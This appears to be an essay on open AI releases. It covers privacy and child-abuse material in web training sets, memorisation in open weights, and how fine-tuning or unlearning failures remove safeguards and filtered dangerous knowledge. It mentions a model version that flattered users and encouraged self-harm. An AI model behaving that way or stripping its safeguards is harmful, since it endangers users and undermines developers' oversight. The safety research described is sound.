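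Critics can also ask who speaks for the community. A broadcaster or council may refuse a use that many members would welcome, or accept one that others find offensive. The CARE principles depend on some legitimate way to make these decisions, which a licence cannot provide. But releasing data without restrictions is also a decision made on everyone's behalf, and nobody can reverse it once others have copied the data. If a community regards material as sacred, or outsiders could easily exploit it, this is a good reason to start with restrictions and relax them later. The case for starting with restrictions is weaker for ordinary speech, where the main danger may be that too few people build anything for the language.

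### An open model for a minority dialect

In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) imagine an organisation that trains a language model on a minority community's dialect. It publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. The organisation hopes that local developers, teachers and civic bodies will build the model into the community's digital services and so gain more control over their own technology.

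This is a model release by any of the usual checklists, but it may still achieve nothing the organisation hoped for. Paris and Rismani call such cases failures of openness. They analyse them with ideas from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with complex systems such as aircraft. Engineers in this field have found that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because people, machines and institutions interact in ways nobody planned for. For instance, a car's brakes and its self-driving software may each work as designed, but the car is unsafe if the software brakes too late. Paris and Rismani draw five lessons from this field, each of which identifies something that could go wrong with the dialect model.

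Developers should judge a model's openness by what its intended users can do with it, as well as by its files and licence. If few speakers of a dialect know how to fine-tune a model, or can pay for the computing, their right to modify it has little practical value.

The second lesson is that failures rarely have causes so simple that training courses and a grant would fix them. Regulations might restrict the community's digital infrastructure. Technical guides and online discussions might never appear in the dialect, and discrimination might keep its speakers out of the places where developers meet. Even someone with the money and the skills could face these barriers.

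The third lesson is that people may not know what "open source" allows them to do. The organisation's staff know that anyone can download the model and alter it. A local teacher may never have heard the term, or may think it means only that the service is free. She then doesn't know that she has the right to download and alter the model, and she won't learn of it from advertising that calls the model open source.

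The fourth lesson is that problems can also begin long before the release. The organisation may have trained the model on a dataset that neither it nor the community owns. If the dataset's owner stops publishing new versions, the community cannot keep the model up to date in the same way. If speakers want some of their recordings removed, they may have nobody to ask. Te Hiku avoided this by taking charge of the recordings from the start.

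The last lesson is that users can lose the benefits of openness over time. A local school might adapt the model in its first year with the organisation's help, but then lack the staff and budget to maintain it. If the school has to call the organisation whenever something breaks, it is almost as dependent as a customer of a closed service. Paris and Rismani therefore want developers to consider before a release whether users can maintain a system as well as start using it.

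The example is fictional, so it shows how a fully open release could fail its users but not how often this happens, though Mozilla's figures on production suggest that lack of support is a common obstacle. Stretching the word "openness" to cover chip prices, discrimination and school budgets is also risky, because a developer controls none of these and could use them to excuse a poor release. It seems clearer to use the word only for what the developer publishes and to assess separately whether the intended users have become freer.

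Keeping the dialect model closed would not have helped its speakers either, because they could not have adapted it even with money and expertise. But outsiders may be better placed than the community to use what the organisation has published. A company could build a product on the model, or a hostile government could use it to monitor conversations in a dialect that its officials don't understand. In that case the release would leave the speakers worse off, although it was meant for them. The organisation could reduce this risk by asking the community before publishing, and make the benefits more likely by paying local staff to maintain the model afterwards.

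## What privacy and safety problems begin in the training data?

Te Hiku Media could ask the people it recorded for permission. Developers of large AI models mostly train on text and pictures from the public web, and they contact almost none of the people who made this material or appear in it. Any private or illegal content in the data can affect every model trained on it, whether the model's weights are open or closed.

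### How developers build a web-scale dataset

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away. DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, is one of the largest public sets of captioned pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators built CommonPool from Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They extracted each picture's web address and the description that websites attach for people who can't see it. They then downloaded 16.8 billion pictures, discarded those that their filters classed as toxic or sexually explicit, marked the position of any faces, and removed duplicates. This left 12.8 billion captioned pictures.

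CommonPool's curators published a table of image URLs and captions, with a script that downloads the images, so everyone who uses the dataset scrapes the web again. They warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive information and said it was for academic research, but the table's licence allows commercial use. By the time of the study, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

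### Why public material is not free to reuse

Hong and colleagues argue that scraping the web can violate privacy even when the material was already public, which is the usual defence of the practice. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information respects privacy if it fits the expectations of the setting the information came from. In one of their examples, with the details disguised, a high school student gave a news site an interview and a photograph for an article about attending a queer event. The student agreed to appear in that article, but nobody asked whether the photograph could be used to train AI. CommonPool contains it with a caption that names the student.

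Collecting scattered facts also makes them easier to find. An old photograph on a forgotten blog is public, but few people will come across it, and this obscurity protects the person in it until somebody adds the photograph to a searchable table. Most of the material went online before generative AI became popular, so the people who posted it could hardly have agreed to this use.

Still, people who post something publicly give up some control over it. Search engines have crawled the web for decades, and most site owners welcome them. But a search engine sends readers to the original page, which its owner can still change or delete, while a training set can keep the material after the page is gone.

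The European Union's data protection rules cover personal information even if it is public, and anyone who uses it needs a legal basis, such as consent. California and Oregon instead exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption doesn't cover mass scraping, because a company must have reasonable grounds to believe that people made the information public themselves, and a crawler can't distinguish a deliberate post from a leak. This is their interpretation of the statutes, not a court ruling.

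### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool (12.8 million entries) in April 2025. About a fifth of the pictures no longer loaded. Software read any text in the rest and flagged possible names, identity numbers and similar details. It made many mistakes, so the researchers checked flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm. They searched mainly in English and treat their totals as minimums.

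The training data included credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, American social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

The researchers counted job applications more systematically. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible and apparently genuine résumés or cover letters. They then searched for each applicant online and matched 168 of the documents to a profile or news article that shared at least three details. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the whole should contain about 168,000 such documents, and the researchers put the range at 136,000 to 200,000. Some applicants had listed a disability, their religion or a criminal record. Others had included their children's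 dates of birth or the contact details of referees, who had posted nothing themselves.

CommonPool's main privacy measure was to blur faces, which the download script does by default wherever the curators' software had detected one. The researchers ran a commercial detector from Amazon on 100,000 random pictures, and in 1,445 of them it detected a face where the curators' software had found none. The researchers checked these pictures and found real people in 854. The rest were drawings or errors. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million pictures with unblurred faces, with an estimated range of 100 to 119 million.

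Most of the missed faces were less than about 20 pixels square, so they would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 pictures also included a name. Blurring also leaves the caption unchanged, and any user can switch it off. The curators had found that models trained on blurred pictures performed about as well as those trained on unblurred ones, but they could not enforce blurring because they distributed links and each user downloaded the pictures separately.

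### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

CommonPool was a successor to LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. The German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B in 2022 and had also used Common Crawl to build it. Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on part of LAION-5B. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, received a tip about public datasets. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen keywords in image descriptions that suggested child sexual abuse material.

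Thiel's team could not check for child sexual abuse images by eye, because American law bars most institutions from viewing them, according to a 404 Media report reposted by the AI Incident Database. The team instead used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This finds only images that have already been reported, so the team also searched for pictures that resembled the matches. In the first segment they examined, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel (2023) reports in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that this method found many previously unknown candidates, which outside organisations then verified. The team found 3,226 suspected cases in total, of which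 outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media.

LAION had used its own filters before the release, but one of its members had written in a public chat that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". On 19 December 2023, LAION withdrew the dataset and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before the report came out. The complaint seems fair, because people who find a security flaw normally warn the maintainers first, and in this case offenders may also have learned from the publicity where to look.

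LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied more than 16 million fingerprints of known material, and Thiel supplied some from the Stanford study (LAION, 2024). LAION had computed fingerprints of its own pictures in 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the two sets without anyone opening a suspect link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

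LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the true number could be higher, because the comparison would have missed abuse images that LAION's partners didn't already know about. LAION partly allowed for this by removing about 65 million more entries that its software rated as very probably explicit and whose captions contained suspicious keywords.

### Publication spread the harm and exposed it

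LAION could take down its own table but not the copies on other people's computers. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean up when no central authority hosts the pictures. LAION gave owners of old copies a way to clean them, but it depends on the owners choosing to do so. They can compare their copy with the new version and delete every entry missing from the new one. Tens of millions of the missing entries are harmless, so the comparison doesn't show which links led to images of abuse.

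Models trained on the old data also remained in use. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit pictures. That version remained easily available until the company Runway removed it that same week, eight months after the original report.

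CommonPool has similar problems. One website that accounts for about 0.4 per cent of its entries, some 50 million pictures, now requires a login. The pictures' captions are still in CommonPool's table, and people who downloaded the pictures earlier may still have them. Hong and colleagues also traced one social security number to a document on a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had taken the number from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the dataset.

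Yet outsiders discovered both problems because the datasets were public. Thiel's informant needed only the captions, and Hong and colleagues didn't have to ask anyone's permission. They could not have audited a private dataset this way. A company that scrapes the same web for a closed model will probably collect some of the same material. It may filter that material better, since large companies can afford more staff and software, but outsiders can't check. Hong and colleagues report that two closed image generators, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, also trained on parts of LAION-5B.

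Publishing the data did not lead to quick discovery either. LAION-5B had been public since 2022, but revealing what it contained took a tip and a specialist with the right tools. As with OpenSSL, few of its many users had examined it.

The audits may also discourage developers from disclosing their training data. LAION faced a scandal after publishing its data, a risk that a company avoids if it never says what it trained on. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own study might encourage secrecy, though they point out that developers were already disclosing little.

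### Remedies and their limits

Filtering before release is the most useful remedy, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But a filter that wrongly passed only one in every thousand of CommonPool's entries would let through 12.8 million. LAION concluded that automatic classifiers alone cannot keep abuse images out and advised other developers to obtain fingerprint lists from child protection organisations. Personal information is harder to filter because no such list exists, and a name in a caption may belong to a film star or a hospital patient.

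Opt-out signals let website owners refuse in advance. The most common is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. Common Crawl obeys it, but many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after Common Crawl had taken the snapshots behind CommonPool. CommonPool's download tool ignores robots.txt but respects a tag on individual pictures, so an owner would have to tag every picture on the site. The Open Source Initiative's *Data is the key to Open Source AI* describes work on better signals by Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work, and by a group at the IETF, an internet standards body. Better signals may help writers and artists who run their own sites, but they will do less for someone whose picture is on another person's site, because the site's owner sets the signal.

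Removal requests put the burden on the people in the data. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, works with a tool that lets people search for their information and ask for its removal, but they must first suspect that it is there. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. LAION stored no pictures, but its table of links led many people to them. Even if a request succeeds, the data remains in existing copies, so the person would have to find and ask every developer who had one. LAION once offered a search tool to help people find themselves in the data, but a stalker could have used it just as easily to find someone else.

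Gated access keeps a dataset available to researchers without offering it to everyone. Applicants for Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. LAION therefore has a record of who has the data, which would help if it had to announce another removal. Apache had no such list when it needed to warn the users of Log4j. But whoever controls access also decides who can audit the dataset, and might turn away someone with only a vague suspicion, like Thiel's informant. LAION's method could also be used on closed datasets. A company could compare its private data with the fingerprint lists while an independent auditor checked the process, and neither would need to publish anything.

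Some developers train partly on synthetic data, which other models generate. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known example. This reduces the need to copy real people's documents, but the model that generates the data was usually trained on the web itself and may repeat what it learned. Researchers disagree about how much models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on other models' output.

Finally, a developer can publish a description of the data and keep the data itself private, which the Open Source AI Definition permits when nobody is allowed to share the data. This avoids spreading people's records further, but both audits required access to the data itself. CommonPool's curators correctly described their dataset as likely to contain sensitive information, but that description didn't help anyone find out whose passport was in it.

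### Treating data as a commons

The Open Source Initiative and Open Future, a European think tank, have looked for alternatives to publishing all training data or none of it. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) sets out proposals that followed a workshop they held in Paris in October 2024. It calls for separate rules for each kind of data that the Open Source AI Definition distinguishes, from freely reusable to confidential. Open Future had already argued for managing training sets as a commons, a shared resource with rules that stop companies from taking it over. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) lists six principles for this.

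A trust or cooperative might hold the data, decide who may use it and for what, and share some of the gains with the people it came from. Tarkowski also recommends recording where data came from, anonymising it before release, and passing laws that require transparency. A trust could do much that individuals can't, such as track who holds copies and negotiate for thousands of people. Like any community body that controls data, it would still have to establish its right to speak for them.

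Competition is a further obstacle. Some groups have built training sets, such as the text collection Common Corpus, using only openly licensed or out-of-copyright material. Tarkowski acknowledges that these sets are small compared with the web, which puts developers who use only such data at a disadvantage. Voluntary schemes will probably stay small as long as only careful developers face this disadvantage, which is a good argument for rules that apply to everybody.

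### The EU's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that this rule covers open-source models. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including users' conversations and synthetic data. They must also explain how they removed illegal content and list the top 10 per cent of websites by volume of material scraped, though small companies may list fewer. To protect trade secrets, the template does not require developers to reveal the exact mix of data or list individual works.

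After Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B, such a summary could have shown the public which models had trained on the dataset, though it could not have revealed the images itself. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. A summary is therefore most useful when somebody can also inspect the datasets it names.

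The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Four passed their assessment, including the one for Apertus, an open Swiss model, which got top marks. The summary for Microsoft's Phi did not pass. In March the same researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. They argued that rich companies could publish summaries if small open-source teams could.

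Most of the large American developers had published summaries by the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. The lab, where two of the January study's researchers work, found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders can't look up the pages. xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child abuse material. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, but anyone can check the omissions.

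Developers that released their models' weights did not necessarily disclose information about their training data. The lab found a training data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models are among the most popular open-weight models.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrections. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would let at least some outsiders see closed systems. But the Commission has said it will not check whether particular works were in the training data, so a person who suspects that a model was trained on their résumé still has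 to rely on the developer's answer.

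## What changes once model weights are published?

When a developer trains a model on a dataset that contains someone's résumé, that person faces a second risk, because the weights may store some of the text. Publishing the weights lets anyone look for that text. The developer can then no longer remove it from every copy, and has much the same difficulty removing dangerous knowledge or fixing faulty safeguards.

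### How anyone can measure memorisation

A language model mostly learns general things from its training texts, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but it sometimes stores a particular passage closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers call this memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage from its training data, the weights must contain it in some form, but they may also contain passages that the model doesn't output.

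A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chance q that it will reproduce a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier ones correctly. If a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, then q = 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

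Suppose someone gives the model the same opening words again and again. The chance that n attempts all miss the passage is (1 − q)^n, so the chance p of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

For an even chance, p is 0.5, and the 50-token passage takes about 135 attempts. A 95 per cent chance takes about 580. The result is very sensitive to how confident the model is about each token:

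| Probability of each of 50 tokens | Chance of the whole passage (q) | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | About 48,600 |

In ordinary prose, several words could plausibly come next at almost every step, so a passage the model has not memorised will hardly ever score as high as those in the first three rows.

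With open weights, a researcher can run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to find the chance that the model will produce it, instead of sampling repeatedly. Some closed services don't supply these probabilities, so an outsider has to keep sampling. A passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of appearing at least once, and if it didn't appear, the researcher would have learned very little. The company that runs the service could do the exact calculation, but it has no obvious reason to publish a bad result.

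### Books stored in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles on which several developers had trained their models. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest to include famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which for *The Great Gatsby* meant about 27,000 tests. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

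To check that this threshold was high enough, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one new novel, the most likely of roughly 62,000 passages had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion.

The models had memorised very little of most books, with striking exceptions. The next table shows how much of two novels falls within passages the models would reproduce at the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by one of the authors who sued Meta.

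| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet when the researchers sampled passages at random from all of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6 per cent of them from this model. An average like this, which developers often cite in court, is almost useless for judging how much of a particular book a model has memorised.

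Extraction can also be easier than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the model picks its tokens at random. When Cooper and colleagues instead searched for the most probable continuation of "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book.

Larger models generally memorised more, and so did newer versions of Llama. But models of similar size differed a good deal. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 per cent for a DeepSeek model and 6 per cent for one of Alibaba's. Developers can influence how much a model memorises, for instance by removing duplicate texts before training. Openness itself has no effect on this. Closed models may well have memorised just as much, but outsiders can measure it better in open ones.

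Publishing weights could put open developers at a legal disadvantage. If a court decided that a model contains a copy of a book, publishing the weights might count as distributing the book, whereas a company that keeps its weights private distributes only the model's output. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, though they would not protect a developer who had knowingly increased memorisation.

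### Personal data and requests for erasure

Models memorise popular novels easily because people quote them all over the web. Cooper and colleagues found that a model could often reproduce famous lines that many websites repeat, even from books it had otherwise hardly memorised. A résumé posted once is therefore probably at much less risk than a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages. But a low average for personal records could still conceal one patient's entire medical history, just as an average of 0.6 per cent was compatible with storing all of *1984*. Nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others, so a developer can't rule this out without testing.

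When a model's weights are published, someone who suspects that it was trained on their private letter can test this by downloading the model and calculating the probability it assigns to the letter, without showing the letter to any company. But a stranger who has the first few lines can use the same weights to try to recover the rest.

European data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Deleting a record from a training set does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The developer of a closed model can block the record from appearing in the output, train the model further to suppress it, or retrain without it and switch every user to the new version. Only retraining reliably removes the record from the weights, and it is very expensive. The other two methods at least protect the person from most users, if the company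 uses them.

The developer of an open model can do all of this to its own copy and publish a corrected version, but the old one stays on other people's computers. Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025, long after interest in the model had peaked. Meta doesn't know who most of the people with copies are, so it cannot pass on a request for erasure. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have done with bootleg DVDs, and might do the same with models. Such an order would work against a company or a hosting site, but would be hard to enforce against everyone who has downloaded the model.

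Developers of open models have to protect people before release, by filtering the training data and testing the finished weights.

### The privacy of running a model locally

Open weights can also protect privacy, because people can run a model on their own computers. A therapist who uses a closed service to summarise notes has to send them to the company's servers and rely on the company to keep its promises about storing and reusing them, and to keep intruders out. If the model runs on a computer in the therapist's office, the notes stay on that computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main benefits of open weights. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, wrote the framework together.

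The privacy benefit of open weights comes from running the model locally, which many users don't do. People who use a hosting company send it their text just as they would to OpenAI, though they can at least choose the host. The largest models need costly hardware, so a small therapy practice will probably have to use a weaker one. Running the model locally also keeps data private only if the software around it doesn't send the data elsewhere. If a therapist fine-tunes the model on patient notes and then shares the result, the new weights may have memorised some of those notes.

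The gains and losses also fall on different people. Running a model locally protects the people who type into it, while publishing its weights puts at risk the people whose data it was trained on, who may never have heard of it.

### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up several kinds of control, including the ability to see how the model is used. Nobody else can see what a therapist or a criminal does with a local copy.

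Publishing a model's weights also removes the developer's power to recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have warned people and offered a replacement, but the faulty copies would have kept working. A company that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it can't reverse that decision. This permanence is a problem only when the model is dangerous, and users have reason to value it, as Anthropic's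 customers discovered when an export order cut them off from Fable 5.

A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. It can also attach hidden marks to the output that identify it as AI-generated. Someone who runs a published model privately can skip all of these measures. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open models use indirect evidence instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services and checks on the adapted versions that people post publicly. They acknowledge that this evidence is incomplete, and it will miss anyone who downloads a model and tells nobody.

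Fixes also reach users more slowly. The developer of a closed model can correct a flaw for everyone at once, but a corrected open model helps only those who install it, and many people will be using a version that somebody else adapted from the flawed one. The maintainers of the software library Log4j had the same problem, but they could offer a fix that worked in nearly every program. A company that has spent months fine-tuning the old weights may have to repeat that work on the new ones. Tse and colleagues also warn that a large share of applications now depend on a few open models, so one uncorrected flaw can make many products fail in the same way.

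Developers often publish separate filters along with a model to screen what users ask and what the model answers. These filters prevent accidents and save honest downstream developers from building their own, but anyone can run the model without them. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model and share the altered version.

Closed models are not secure either. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to an international review of AI safety research, reported that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time if they had ten attempts. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, which can weaken the safeguards much as fine-tuning an open model does. However, the company keeps the chance to notice an attack and respond to it.

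### How harmless changes weaken safeguards

People can also remove safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite 2023 research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets made models more likely to answer harmful requests. For example, a clinic might fine-tune a model on its appointment letters to teach it the clinic's style. The letters contain nothing dangerous, but training on them changes the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests.

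*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested a technique called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. The protection worked well at first, but it quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the harmful topic.

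This matters for responsibility because the clinic has done nothing wrong and may not know that anything has changed. The original developer tested different weights, so the clinic would have to repeat the safety tests after each round of fine-tuning. But like the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, it may assume that somebody further up the supply chain has dealt with the problem. This can also happen with closed models, but there the company providing the fine-tuning service can run the tests itself.

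### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but they can try to make it safer beforehand. The most promising method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biological information that might help someone make a weapon.

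The filtering began with a list of technical terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. A program searched all the training data and kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, which was more than 90 per cent of them. A small AI model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then determined which of the remaining documents to discard. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

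The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms, about 8 per cent of the data in the main phase of training. A third had the same filter in the main phase, but its short final phase also included documents that the small AI model had cleared. Because the models were otherwise the same, any difference between them must have come from the filtering.

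To measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues used published multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They found that always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

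The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model after the researchers fine-tuned them on biology texts related to the test. This fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and used about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models.

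Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. Circuit breaking did help here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper needs the model less. That is true for a single fact, but perhaps less so for a long project in which the model has to connect many papers.

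These were small models that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and a multiple-choice test is very different from laboratory work. Other studies suggest that the method might work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the filter had the same effect on medical text as cutting the computing power for training by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which counters the concern that a model must understand a subject before it can decline to discuss it.

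How durable the protection is depends on what one compares it with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data for models that biologists use to study proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and hardly affected their other work. But training on the missing proteins restored the ability, at a computing cost of about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard for less than $100.

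O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. They think the data would be the harder part, since the research set they used, including its questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering is therefore a real obstacle for someone who has a model but no collection of dangerous texts, but a weak one for a laboratory that has the texts and the skill.

### Where filtering has done less

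OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, after filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which mainly describes OpenAI's pre-release tests, compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the reduction seemed to have had little effect.

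This contradicts O'Brien and colleagues less directly than it may appear to. A capable model may need only a few examples to learn a fact, so halving a dataset may not prevent the model from learning it. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared models that differed only in their data. Still, people use gpt-oss, while the models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were built for research. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on the details. They add that developers seldom say how much data they removed, which makes it hard to find out which details matter.

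The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by experts from many countries, finds that filtering training data works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Removing abusive text, for instance, doesn't reliably produce a model that refuses to write it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific procedure consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, while a model can work out from ordinary language how to insult someone.

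Hacking is a particularly awkward case for filtering because it depends on skills that developers want their models to have. The reasoning that finds a missing length check in OpenSSL is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. A developer could leave virology papers out of the training data and still sell an excellent coding assistant, but a model trained without material on software flaws would be of little use to the maintainers of curl. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a conflict between safety and usefulness, since coding is among the most valuable things models do. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence at all. If it can't, filtering will be least effective in a field where models are already very capable.

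### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to train the finished model so that later changes are less likely to undo its safeguards. Some methods, called unlearning, try to erase dangerous knowledge. Others simulate attacks during training and reward the model when its safeguards still work.

Methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning have had disappointing results. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of these methods often describe models that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the same methods, the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or the fluency of its writing. Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge instead of removing it, so later training can bring it back, including personal data that someone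 wanted erased.

O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They had another AI model rewrite scientific documents with errors, then mixed the altered documents into the training data. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

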